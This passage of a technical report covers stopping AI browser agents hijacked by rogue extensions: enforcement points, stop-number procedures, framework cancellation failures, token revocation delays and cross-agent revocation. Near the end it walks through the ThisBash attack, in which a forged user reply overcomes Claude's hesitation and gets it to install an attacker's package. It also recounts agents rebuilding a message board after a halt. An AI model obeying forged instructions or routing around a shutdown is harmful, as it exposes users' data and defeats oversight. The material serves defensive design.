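The delays in this table are estimates of the time from the stop command until the enforcement point blocks new reads. They exclude the time needed to detect the problem, decide to issue the command, and finish any work already under way.

| Enforcement point | What passes through it | Likely delay | Can a rogue extension tamper with it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
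| Text to the model | Whatever the model reads | One model step, about 5 to 15 seconds, if the model obeys | Yes, by editing the page or forging the prompt | Direct browser commands, and models that ignore the text |
| Program loop | The model's tool calls and their results | Milliseconds on the same computer, longer from the cloud, and up to a full step if it checks once per cycle | It can forge requests, but cannot normally change the loop | Direct browser commands, and reads inside a tool call that has started |
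| Agent's extension | All page reads by that extension | Milliseconds | It can send false messages, but cannot rewrite the background script | Direct browser commands, other agents and the rogue extension's own reading |
| Browser's automation interface | Clicks, screenshots and other debugger commands | Milliseconds | Not normally | Text taken through the scripting permission, and panel commands that use another route |
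| Browser's main process | Page loads, screenshots, file reads and new script injections | Milliseconds | Not without a browser flaw | Reads by scripts already in a page |
| Network path | Web requests | Seconds to minutes for a new rule | Yes if the block is an extension, no if it is outside the browser | Text already loaded, and often connections already open |
| Provider's servers | Prompts, tool calls and text sent to the model | Seconds to minutes | No, but it may block the request for a stop | Direct browser commands and the rogue extension's own reading |

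### Keeping the stop signal away from the attacker

A gate can stop data reads only if it receives the order to close. A rogue extension that can alter a web page can hide the stop button, cover it or intercept the click. If the page sends the order to the provider as an ordinary web request, an extension with declarativeNetRequest can block it. Having the page check with a server every few seconds whether the agent may continue is no safer, because the extension could redirect the check to a prepared response that always allows the agent to continue.

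For the same reason, the stop button should be in the browser's own toolbar or menus, not in a panel that loads a web app, as Gemini's panel does. Its signal should go straight to the code that blocks reads. An agent extension can come close to this with a toolbar button or a keyboard shortcut, because Chrome can deliver either one to the extension's background script without going through a web page.

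Some stop signals have to cross the internet, for instance when a company's security team stops an agent on an employee's laptop. The designer can make such an agent stop whenever it no longer receives messages from the server. Perez describes a common arrangement in chemical plants in which a loss of power or signal drives the process to a safe state. A browser agent could similarly need a signed permission that expires after 10 seconds unless a server renews it. An extension that blocked the renewals would then stop the agent. Each renewal needs a fresh number or time stamp so that the extension cannot record a renewal and send it again later.

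With an expiring permission, a dropped connection also stops the agent, and an attacker can use that to interrupt the user's work. If the permission lasts ten seconds, the agent can still make about 3 reads before it expires at one page every 3 seconds, or 200 at 20 reads per second. An expiring permission is therefore a backup for a local gate that stops reads immediately.

The component that holds the stop state should be inaccessible to whatever it controls. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a test of this principle on an AI system that modifies itself. A separate program has to authorise each change, and when the operator sets the permitted level of autonomy to zero, the program refuses every change, including harmless ones. The test covered a fixed set of attacks and checked only the program's decisions, not whether an authorised change would have lasted. A browser stop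 should likewise refuse every read after an alarm, because separating harmless reads from harmful ones would depend on the same judgement that a forged request is designed to fool.

### Kill switches sold as extensions

An extension that claims to stop AI agents has the same kinds of permissions as the rogue extension. The isolation that protects an agent's extension from attackers also keeps a kill-switch extension from accessing its internals.

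The Chrome Web Store listing for AI Browser Guard, a beta product last updated in March 2026, gives enough detail to apply the test of complete mediation. The product runs content scripts on every page and checks for signs of automation tools such as Playwright and Selenium. Its emergency switch clears automation flags, revokes the permissions the user has delegated to agents through it, and broadcasts stop commands to all tabs.

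Revoking those permissions stops only what the product can block. A content script can cancel many clicks because a click produces an event in the page that the script can intercept. Reading text produces no such event, so when Claude's extension collects the text of an email, a content script from another extension has nothing to cancel. The listing also doesn't describe any way to refuse commands that go straight to the browser. Going by the listing, the switch may well interrupt an agent's clicking, but a buyer has no reason to assume that it stops the agent from reading.

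The product's scripts run in the same pages as the attacker's, so a rogue extension could remove a warning the product placed there. An extension with Chrome's management permission can also disable other extensions, except those an employer has force-installed.

That permission could also make a kill-switch extension more useful by letting it disable the agent's extension, which sending messages to tabs cannot do. The kill switch would still have no control over an agent built into the browser. Blocking web requests, as CELLMATE does, would work on more kinds of agent but would not stop them from reading text already on the screen. A buyer should find out which of these methods a product uses. A product that only sends messages to tabs may be worth having as an alarm, but it should not be the only stop.

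### Which points to choose

A browser maker should put the gate in the main process, where it can stop commands from injected code as well as from the model. The gate has to cover page text, screenshots, local files and new script injections. The browser should also cut off scripts that the agent has already placed in pages. The stop button belongs in the toolbar. Pressing it should close the gate before asking the provider to end the session, because injected code could keep reading while the browser waited for a reply.

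The maker of an agent extension cannot change the browser, so the best available place to enforce the stop is the extension's background script. One stop flag should apply to every session, and the extension should check it before each read and before sending any text to the model. The toolbar button or keyboard shortcut should set the flag locally, without going through a web page or server. A second stop on the provider's servers is worthwhile because it ends cloud sessions and keeps the model from issuing more calls. The maker should tell customers that neither stop covers a compromised browser panel or an extension that reads mail by itself.

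A company's security team usually cannot change the code of either product, but it can control how employees' browsers are set up. Chrome's enterprise policies let administrators block extensions, limit employees to an approved list, and keep permitted extensions off particular sites. If the team bars the agent's extension from the mail and personnel systems, the browser enforces the ban even before any alarm is raised. Meng and colleagues suggest using such policies to stop anything else in the browser from interfering with their extension. An approved list would also keep out many rogue extensions, but not an approved one that later turns malicious.

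During an attack, the team can disable the agent by policy, block the provider's address on the affected computer, ask the provider to suspend the workspace, and revoke the user's sessions. A policy change may take minutes to reach a laptop, or longer if the laptop is offline. None of these measures is likely to take effect before the first read, so the team should decide beforehand which sites the agent may never open.

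## Stopping reads that are already under way

A closed gate blocks new reads, but an agent usually has other work under way when someone presses stop. A page may be half loaded, a tool call may be queued, and a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one started) may be working on its own. Any of these can release private text after the screen shows that the task has stopped.

Reads are especially likely to be under way because many agents start them early. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a common approach in which the program around the model starts a read as soon as the model has written the call, without waiting for the rest of the reply. Starting early saves seconds on every read. Writes and anything that needs approval wait until the reply ends. But if the connection drops, the program may discard the reply and request a new one while a read from the old reply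 is still running. A stop that cancels only the calls in the current reply would miss that read.

### Four conditions for a true stop

Khan set out four conditions that an agent framework, a software library for building agents, must meet for its stop controls to work as users expect:

1. While a run is waiting for approval, none of the actions it is supposed to hold back takes effect.
2. An action that the user rejects never takes effect.
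3. When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, none of the run's actions takes effect.

None of the six frameworks that Khan tested met all four. Each test ran a tiny workflow of ordinary functions without an AI model, so any failure came from the framework's own code and not from a model's choices. The functions wrote to a log when an action took effect, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

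Parallel work caused the most serious failure. When an agent does two things at once, an approval request pauses only its own branch. In the five frameworks that can ask before an action, the other branch's action took effect during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop it. Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request went ahead during the pause. Answering faster would not have helped, because the framework finished the whole step before it could accept an answer.

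Resuming can repeat work. LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens again. Three other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

Whether a cancellation works depends on how the tool runs. In the Python frameworks, a tool on a separate worker thread completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even ordinary asynchronous code kept running to completion, because JavaScript cannot interrupt it from outside. Browser extensions also use JavaScript, so their makers should expect the same problem.

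The frameworks differed most on timeouts. In three of them, an action took effect after the program had received a timeout. CrewAI made the program wait past the deadline, and the action still took effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Equivalent in a browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during a pause | All five frameworks that ask before an action | One mail read waits for the user while another continues |
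| An action repeats on resume | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript | The agent rereads the mailbox and sends the text to the model again |
| Cancelled work takes effect | All six frameworks | Email text reaches the model after the panel shows "stopped" |
| Work takes effect after a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI | A slow mailbox finishes loading after the deadline, and the agent reads it |

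### How often the failures occur

The parallel failure can occur only when the model plans a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. Khan measured how often models produce this plan, using ten tasks written for the purpose. GPT-4o produced it in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. The provider also matters, since Llama almost never produced the plan when served by a different one.

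Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. The sensitive action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Every time a model produced the risky plan, LangGraph did not block the action.

Those tasks were chosen to provoke the failure, so 215 in 1,200 is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, none of the 71 groups of calls that contained a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. About one turn in seven contained parallel calls, and nearly all of these were groups of reads. This pattern makes the failure rarer for payments and refunds, but it makes reads of private data harder to stop, because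 several may be running when the stop arrives.

Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures in the issue trackers of three projects. Five were about parallel approvals, six were about repeated work on resume, and two were about cancelled work that kept running. Nobody reported an action taking effect while they were still deciding whether to allow it, so the evidence for that failure comes from the tests. The count is a minimum, since users may not notice a late action or may blame the tool for it.

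### An external gate for every action

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the agent framework. The tool must request permission from SoundGate before an action takes effect. SoundGate blocks the action if someone has cancelled the run, the same action has already gone ahead, or the user has rejected it. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise, it allows the action.

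The framework may still start work at the wrong time, but SoundGate now refuses the late action. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause.

SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write in a test of 20 customer-service tasks, and it refused none of the 20 legitimate writes. In a separate load test on a workstation, with 128 programs sending requests at once, it handled about 12,000 admissions per second while saving each decision to disk. Each request in that test typically took about 7 milliseconds, so the 1.1-millisecond delay and the 12,000-per-second rate were not achieved together. Both delays are tiny compared with a model step of several seconds. Even at 20 reads per second, two checks of 1.1 milliseconds would take up less than 5% of the time between reads.

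SoundGate's guarantee depends on complete mediation, the rule that every action must pass its check. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool's actions bypass SoundGate. In Khan's stronger versions, the operating system blocks the tool's network connections to everything except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. If SoundGate itself is unavailable, connected tools must refuse to act.

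Khan also assumes the tools are honest, so the design does not cover code that a rogue extension has injected into a browser panel.

### Why a read needs two checks

SoundGate controls actions such as emails, payments and deletions, but not reads. While it holds an email for approval, other branches of the task can continue reading. Khan writes, "A hold fences actions, not knowledge." The design suits an agent whose main danger is issuing a wrong refund, but a rogue extension may be built only to obtain the text of the user's mail.

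If a detector suspends one of a browser agent's mail reads and asks the user whether they requested it, the gate should suspend every other read in the same task. Otherwise the agent could open the next four messages before the user answers.

The designer also has to decide when a read counts as done. An email takes effect when the mail service accepts it for delivery, after which the sender cannot take it back. Similarly, a read takes effect when the system releases data to the caller.

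A stop can still prevent the release of text after a read has begun, provided that the gate checks again before any text leaves. In an agent that uses a cloud model, text leaves first when the extension sends page text to the provider, and again when the agent sends an answer to the panel or to an email address. Khan recommends separate checks when a program authorises a payment and when it collects it, and the same approach fits here.

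A cancellation message cannot replace the second check. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, allows a server to ignore a cancellation if it has already finished the work or cannot stop it. The protocol recommends that the agent's side ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation. In a kill switch, the gate should always discard these late responses.

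Long reads need cancellation checks along the way as well as at the start. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across cloud services and devices, reports a test of 12-stage jobs in which each stage waited 200 milliseconds and then wrote a record. The researchers requested a cancellation after the third stage. Jobs that checked for cancellation before every stage stopped there, while jobs without the check completed all 12, including eight or nine stages after the system had responded to the cancellation. A tool that collects 12 emails in one call should therefore check before each email.

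### The stop-number procedure

A simple on/off flag can block reads during an emergency. But if the user stops a task, clears the alarm and starts another, the flag permits reads again, so a slow result from the old task could get through.

A stop number prevents this. The gate keeps a counter, and the software attaches its current value to every task and all the work it creates. Raising the counter makes all earlier work permanently out of date. The software must attach the number itself, because a model could copy it wrongly or follow a forged instruction to change it.

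When the stop fires, the software does the following:

1. **Raise the stop number.** The gate increases the counter by one and refuses to start new tasks. Without that refusal, the rogue extension could send its request again and receive the new number.
2. **Refuse older requests.** Before every read, the gate compares the request's number with the current one and refuses the request if its number is lower.
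3. **Discard late results.** The gate checks the number again before any text goes to the model, the panel or another program. If the number is old, the software deletes the text, including any copy in a temporary file or log.
4. **Clear queues and scheduled tasks.** The software removes waiting tool calls, cancels retry timers and withdraws open approval prompts. It deletes schedules that the stopped task created and suspends the user's own schedules until the restart.
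5. **Confirm that nothing is running.** The software checks its record of every read, sub-agent and message it has started, and reports anything that has not ended.

The software raises the number before clearing the queue so that the gate will refuse anything the old task adds later, even if the clean-up misses it. If it cleared the queue first, a running task could add another read before the number changed.

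The second check and the release also have to happen as one operation. If the software waits between checking the number and sending the text, a stop can arrive in between. Zhan and colleagues prevent this by making actions and stop commands take turns holding the same lock. An extension's background script runs one piece of JavaScript at a time, so the extension can avoid the gap by sending the text immediately after checking the number.

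Reading from and writing to Chrome's permanent storage takes time, so the extension should keep a working copy of the number in memory. To carry out a stop, it raises the number in memory, saves the new number to storage, and only then reports that the stop is in force. If Chrome shuts down the background script and restarts it, the extension should block every read until it has loaded the saved number. SoundGate follows a similar rule. When Khan killed and restarted it during a run, it still blocked the actions of cancelled runs.

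*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared raising a number with enforcing it. In the test, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The action went ahead in both runs with cancellation alone, and in the one run where the system raised the number but did not check it at the point of action. When the system raised the number and checked it, it refused the action in both runs. It also refused the action after a restart, and when a process that had started before the stop tried to use outdated information. These few runs used harmless stand-ins on local software, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not show how reliably a commercial product would apply it.

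### An example with three tabs

Suppose a forged request tells the agent to summarise the user's calendar, mail and latest document. The task carries stop number 7, and the user presses stop while three tabs are open:

- **Calendar:** The agent has sent the text to the model, which is writing its reply.
- **Mail:** The mailbox is halfway through loading. The senders and subjects have appeared, and a script in the page has begun to collect them.
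- **Document:** The page is ready, but the tool call to read it is still in a queue.

The agent has also set a timer to reload the mailbox after 30 seconds in case the page fails to load.

The gate immediately raises the number to 8 and stops accepting new tasks. Ten milliseconds later, the document call leaves the queue with the number 7, and the gate rejects it, so the document's text never leaves its page.

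The agent's extension also tells the browser to stop loading the mailbox, but the script has already collected 30 senders and subjects. Its result reaches the extension 400 milliseconds after the stop. The result carries the number 7, so the extension deletes it. The text has moved from the page into the extension's memory, but the agent has not sent it to the provider or the rogue extension.

The model's reply arrives after 900 milliseconds, with a summary of the calendar and a call to open the first email. The extension matches the reply to request 7, discards the summary without showing it, and does not run the call. The software has meanwhile cancelled the reload timer. If it had not, the gate would have refused the reload 30 seconds later.

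| Work at the moment of the stop | Software only shows "stopped" | Flag blocks new reads only | Full stop-number procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar summary on its way back | May appear | May appear | Discarded |
| Mailbox text collected by a script | Goes to the model | Goes to the model | Discarded |
| Document read in the queue | Runs | Refused while the flag is on | Refused and removed |
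| Mailbox reload in 30 seconds | Runs | Runs if the user has cleared the flag by then | Cancelled, or refused if missed |

The second check also shortens the draining term in the latency formula. Work already under way takes 900 milliseconds to finish, but the extension releases no more text during that time. A test that measures only when the last operation ends would make this stop look slower than it is.

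Some data remains exposed. The calendar text is on the provider's servers, and a rogue extension's own script could still read the partly loaded mailbox in its tab. The software should therefore close any private tabs the agent opened, but leave alone the tabs the user was already using.

### Sub-agents and delayed jobs

Stopping the main agent may not stop a sub-agent that has already received text from it. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar problem in their smart-home test when the alert came 15 seconds after an assistant began answering questions. By then, 15 of 81 tasks had taken in information from a faulty schedule. Even with the schedule blocked at its source, the lamp received 13 more faulty commands, the same number as with no control.

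Clearing the queues would not have been enough either. Across the late alerts that Zhan and colleagues examined, a stop could still have prevented 76 harmful actions, but agents had already issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run. A stop number covers such work because the gate refuses each request when it arrives.

This only works if a sub-agent inherits the number of the task that created it. If sub-agents instead fetched the current number from the gate, one that started just after the stop would get the new number. The same rule applies to timers, retries and tasks that the agent hands to a cloud service. If a forged request scheduled a summary of new mail every morning, the schedule would keep the old number and fail the next day.

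The block on new tasks matters too, because new agents can repeat the work that was stopped. Zhan and colleagues recount that, before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted its experiments and wiped the software repository its agents had been using as a message board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

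A sub-agent may also be working on more than one task. Zhu and Wang give the example of a worker that works under two separate permissions, one of which the operator has withdrawn. Shutting down the worker would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running might let it continue using the withdrawn permission. Their system lets the legitimate work continue only if a separate, current permission covers exactly the same operation, and it records the change.

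That precision is useful for a company whose employees share an agent. A browser agent on one person's computer should usually stop everything, because the software may be unable to identify which task should keep running. The user can restart a legitimate task later.

### When a whole task tree is quiet

A task tree consists of the original task, its sub-agents and everything they have started or scheduled. Zhu and Wang call the permission behind the original task its root, and they define "root-scoped quiescence" as the state in which that permission can no longer cause a new protected action. A task tree is quiet in this sense when all of the following are true:

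- The system has permanently retired the old permission, and nothing can use it to grant new authority.
- Every place where a protected action could happen has its own check against the old number.
- The system has a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before that check was in place.
- Every sub-agent, queue entry, timer and credential that relied on the old permission has ended, lost its ability to act, or moved to a separate valid permission.
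- Every message between components has ended in acceptance, refusal or expiry.

For a browser agent, the protected action is the release of private data. The definition does not require every program to be idle, because a sub-agent that can no longer read or send anything can finish a calculation harmlessly. It also does not cover deleting information an agent has already seen. A sub-agent that has stopped reading and sending may still hold the text of an email in its conversation, so the software has to delete that copy separately.

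Messages in transit are the easiest part to miss. The browser extension can accurately report that it has no reads running, and the cloud session that it has no work left, while a tool call is still crossing the internet between them. The software therefore has to give each message its own identifier and match it to an outcome. Comparing message totals is less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate can cancel out.

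Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence covers every condition. "Not quiescent" means the system has found something that can still act, such as an unfinished sub-agent. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent", because a component that does not respond may still be working.

The guarantee depends on a complete list of components and truthful reports from them. Zhu and Wang prove it mathematically under those assumptions, and all 17 of their test cases gave the expected result. They did not test it with real cloud providers. If a provider offers no way to check its remaining work or block late actions, the verdict can only be indeterminate.

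Even careful builders find this difficult. Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to their own desktop agent program. It passed the basic test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but failed the full checklist item on stopping.

The stop screen should report what the software has confirmed. If the extension has blocked all local reads but the cloud session has not replied, the screen might read "Reading stopped on this computer. Cloud session not confirmed." Local reads should stay blocked while the software keeps trying to reach the session. If it still does not reply, the user or security team should withdraw the session's access to the accounts.

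## Cutting off accounts and removing the extension

A local stop blocks the agent in one browser, but the user's accounts are still signed in, other programs may have permission to read them, and the rogue extension may be running on other computers. The measures for these problems take from a few seconds to a full day, so a security team should start them all early and let the slow ones run in the background.

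The team should cut off the accounts first, because they give access to the data. It should then trace any access the agent passed on, check other computers that use the same accounts, and remove the extension across the company. But anyone at the affected computer should switch the extension off immediately, before the user signs in to anything again. Otherwise the browser gets a new cookie, and the extension can have the agent use it.

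### Cookies, access tokens and refresh tokens

An agent that reads pages in the user's browser relies on the user's cookies, while one that fetches mail through an API usually relies on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The app receives an access token, which it sends with each request. It often also receives a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Microsoft says access tokens from Entra ID, its sign-in service for organisations, last an hour by default.

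Someone who signs in to a web app through Entra gets two cookies, one from Entra and one from the app. Entra can't withdraw the app's cookie. If the agent has a customer database open in a tab and an administrator ends the user's Entra session, the database may keep accepting its own cookie until it expires. Some apps end a user's sessions once synchronisation with Entra shows that the account is disabled, but Microsoft notes that this synchronisation typically runs only every 20 to 40 minutes. A response plan therefore needs to list the apps that run their own sessions and name someone who can end those sessions for each one.

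### Why a revoked token may still work

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to withdraw a token. The app sends the token to the server that issued it, which checks that the token belongs to that app and then invalidates it. Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but being able to revoke access tokens is only recommended. Revoking a refresh token prevents the app from getting new access tokens, but the current one may still work until it expires.

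Whether revoking an access token stops the reads depends on how the mail service checks tokens. Some tokens are references that the service must look up on the issuing server to find out what they allow, so a revocation takes effect at the next lookup. Others carry their permissions and expiry time in signed form. The service can check these without contacting another server, so it has no way to detect a revocation.

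Entra uses self-contained tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a report on tests by the security company ERNW, explains that an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens. An agent reading one page every 3 seconds could read 1,800 pages in 90 minutes.

Under the standard, a server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or does not recognise it. A script that sends the wrong token will therefore report success while the intended token still works. The responder should attempt a harmless read with that token and check that the service refuses it.

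Only the app that holds a token can use this method, so a company's security team can't use it to revoke an agent provider's tokens. For now, the team has to use each service's administration console or ask the provider to revoke the tokens. A draft IETF standard, *Global Token Revocation* (2026), would let outside parties request the revocation of all of a user's tokens.

An agent's maker can itself use the standard method. According to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Client-side Web Applications*, an app can revoke its access by submitting either its access token or its refresh token, and revoking an access token also revokes the matching refresh token. If the user granted permissions for mail, calendar and documents at different times and the app holds a combined token, one request withdraws them all. A kill switch could send that request as soon as the user presses stop.

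Google can also notify an app when a user's sessions are revoked or their Google account is disabled, if the app's developer has subscribed to these notices. An agent provider could use them to stop the agent automatically when an administrator takes either step.

### Google's delays

A Google Workspace administrator can reset a user's sign-in cookies, which signs the user out in every browser. Google's *Manage a user's security settings* says this can take up to an hour for current Gmail sessions and that the time for other applications varies. In an hour, an agent that reads a page every 3 seconds could read 1,200 pages, and code making 20 reads per second could make 72,000 reads.

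A cookie reset may not cut off all access. If the company uses a third-party single sign-on service, the user's session there may still open the Google account, so the administrator should end that session first. Google says the reset also doesn't sign the user out of apps such as Gmail and Google Drive for desktop, and it lists revoking third-party apps' access as a separate step.

The administrator withdraws that access by removing the app from the user's list of connected applications. The app regains access once the user signs in to it again, and a user who sees during an attack that their assistant has lost its connection may well do so. An administrator can prevent this by blocking the app's permissions or allowing only approved apps.

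### Microsoft's delays and continuous access evaluation

Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation (CAE) to block self-contained tokens before they expire. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, someone changes the password, or another event covered by CAE occurs, Entra notifies services such as Exchange Online, which holds the user's mail. The service then refuses the user's existing token and sends the app back to Entra, where the user must sign in again.

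Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but says it can take up to 15 minutes. ERNW tested four services, trying each event three times and checking every 10 seconds whether the service still accepted the token. Insinuator reports that SharePoint and Teams usually refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to 5 minutes, even after a password reset or an explicit revocation. Microsoft Graph, an interface that many apps use to reach Microsoft 365 data, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three attempts are too few to establish a worst case, so a time budget should use Microsoft's 15 minutes.

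Rules about the user's network location were much faster, taking effect at the next check in every test. They offer little protection here, because an agent in the user's browser normally has the same network address as the user. A new rule written during the attack would take effect more slowly. Microsoft says changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to take effect, though improvements have cut some policy updates to two hours. Removing the user from a group with access to confidential files is therefore a poor emergency measure unless the administrator also revokes the user's sessions.

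CAE covers the main office services but few others. ERNW could inspect tokens for 740 Microsoft resources, and only 33 supported CAE. Power BI and Azure DevOps were among them, but Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, showed no sign of support. Other companies can't add direct support to their own services because Microsoft offers no public interface for it.

The app also has to request a CAE token each time, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own apps often requested ordinary tokens instead. Anyone buying an agent that connects to Microsoft 365 should ask which kind it requests. An administrator can check afterwards in Entra's sign-in logs, which record whether each sign-in used a CAE token.

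A CAE token can last up to 28 hours because the service relies on events to end it early. If nobody notices the rogue extension, no event occurs, and the agent keeps its access for longer than an ordinary token would allow. Only 7 of the 33 resources in ERNW's tests issued such long tokens. Setting any sign-in frequency in the access policy brings the tokens' lifetime back to the usual 60 to 90 minutes.

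An administrator can go further and disable the account. In earlier tests described by Insinuator, the researcher Fabian Bader found that this sometimes ended ordinary tokens as well as CAE tokens. But it also locks out the user, who has usually done nothing wrong. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables an account, access typically returns in 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange. Revoking the sessions is the better first step, unless the agent holds ordinary tokens and the local stop has failed.

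### Stopping the agent without signing the person out

Ending a session that the agent shares with the user signs both of them out. To keep the user signed in, the responder has to stop the agent in the browser, for example by disabling its extension. An agent with its own token or sign-in is easier to cut off without signing the user out.

Some companies give an agent its own identity in Microsoft Entra, called a service principal. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August announcement that CAE can revoke these identities' tokens instantly. If the agent works only through its own identity, an administrator can cut it off without affecting any employee's session.

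| How the agent reaches the data | Measure | Does the person stay signed in? | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's cookie, in the user's browser | Disable the agent in that browser | Yes | None given; seconds by hand |
| The user's cookie at Google | Reset sign-in cookies | No | Up to an hour for Gmail |
| The user's Microsoft 365 session | Revoke sessions, with CAE | No | Up to 15 minutes |
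| The agent's own token at Google | Revoke the token or remove the connected app | Yes | None given |
| The agent's own identity in Entra | Revoke that identity's tokens, with CAE | Yes | Described as instant |
| A separate sign-in in a remote browser | End that session | Yes, if the service can end one session at a time | Depends on the service |

Giving an agent its own access from the start is a good idea because responders can then cut it off without interrupting the user's work. They will hesitate less when they aren't sure an alarm is real.

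### Sub-agents and connected services

Revoking the main agent's access may not cut off the other agents it has given work to. Suppose an employee uses a mail assistant and a travel assistant, both of which can give work to a calendar agent. The calendar agent uses a room-booking agent run by another company. A rogue extension has forged a request to the mail assistant, and the security team wants to withdraw the permission that the mail assistant gave the calendar agent.

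One common method cuts off the calendar agent and everything below it, which would also stop the work that the travel assistant had legitimately requested. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, happens when the calendar agent depends only on the mail assistant and the team's command stops at the company's boundary. The calendar agent then loses its authority, but the room-booking agent keeps working.

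VERA is a method for working out exactly which agents should lose authority. It treats the agents as a network in which each link is a permission that one agent has given another. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of permissions leads back to a trusted starting point, such as the employee. The agents that should lose authority when the team withdraws a link are:

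**T = reach(G) − reach(G − e)**

G is the whole network, e is the withdrawn link, and reach gives the set of agents with an unbroken chain. In the example, the calendar agent still has a chain through the travel assistant, so T is empty and the agent keeps working. If there were no travel assistant, T would contain both the calendar agent and the room-booking agent, whichever company runs them.

When a team withdraws several links at once, the software has to calculate their combined effect. If the team withdraws the permissions from both assistants to the calendar agent, that agent has no chain left. But software that checks each link separately will find that the other one still supports the agent, and will leave the agent's access in place. Liu and colleagues tested checking links separately on 39,991 sets of links in random networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.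 The error is most likely to matter in an emergency, because responders tend to withdraw many permissions together.

The researchers also ran sample workflows in LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. Cutting off everything below the link was correct in 35.7% of cases. Stopping at the boundary of one organisation was correct in 49%, and missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effects crossed that boundary. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these rates don't predict how often a commercial product would fail.

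VERA's calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for a network of 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence for the result takes nearly half a second, but a service does this once per revocation, not before every read.

VERA relies on other software to deliver the revocation to every service. To plan for the delay, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many operations an agent could still carry out by multiplying its rate of operations by the sum of two delays: how long a service may rely on saved permissions, and how long the revocation takes to arrive. If a service saves permissions for 5 minutes and the revocation takes 40 seconds to arrive, an agent that makes one read every 3 seconds could make about 113 more reads.

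Revoking a token everywhere can still fail to stop work that no longer depends on it. Zhu and Wang point out that the token may already have been used to create another token or to set up a job that runs without checking the original again. In one of their examples, the controller receives confirmation that a cancellation succeeded, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a remote queue has already accepted a message that can still cause an action. The responder therefore has to clear queued or running work as well as revoke access.

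Revoking the top-level permission and everything that depends on it is still safest for one person's browser agent. VERA's precision matters more to a company whose departments share agents.

### Other computers on the same account

An extension in one browser may also be able to command an agent on another computer. In November 2026, Weizman published an attack called ThisBash that does this through Dispatch, which sends tasks to Claude's desktop app. The desktop app can work with local files and run commands, which a browser extension can't normally do.

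Anthropic intended people to use Dispatch from their phones, but it also accepted an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, even though the website had no link to Dispatch. An extension able to run scripts on the site could therefore open Dispatch and send tasks as the user. This worked only if the user was signed in to both the site and the desktop app, Dispatch was turned on, the computer was awake and the app was open.

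In the test, the script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, so the script sent a reassuring reply in the user's name, and Claude went ahead. The package then opened the computer's Calculator app, harmless proof that the attacker's code had run. The researchers say the same step could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer.

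The browser and the desktop app were on the same computer in this test. According to The Hacker News, the researchers described the attack on a second computer but did not demonstrate it. It follows fairly directly from the design of Dispatch, which is meant to connect devices on one account. The researchers reported no real attacks, but they had seen personal Claude accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on their customers' work computers.

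Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, they said the flaw could still be exploited. At that time, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it "for now", according to the help page. Weizman argues that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but has not yet published a test of either.

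A kill switch that covers only one browser can fail when the rogue extension is in another. Suppose the extension is on an employee's home computer and the desktop agent is on their work laptop. The company's security team could stop every browser agent on the laptop without affecting the attack, because the commands come from a browser the team does not manage. The team might also find no suspicious extension on the laptop and conclude that the alarm was false.

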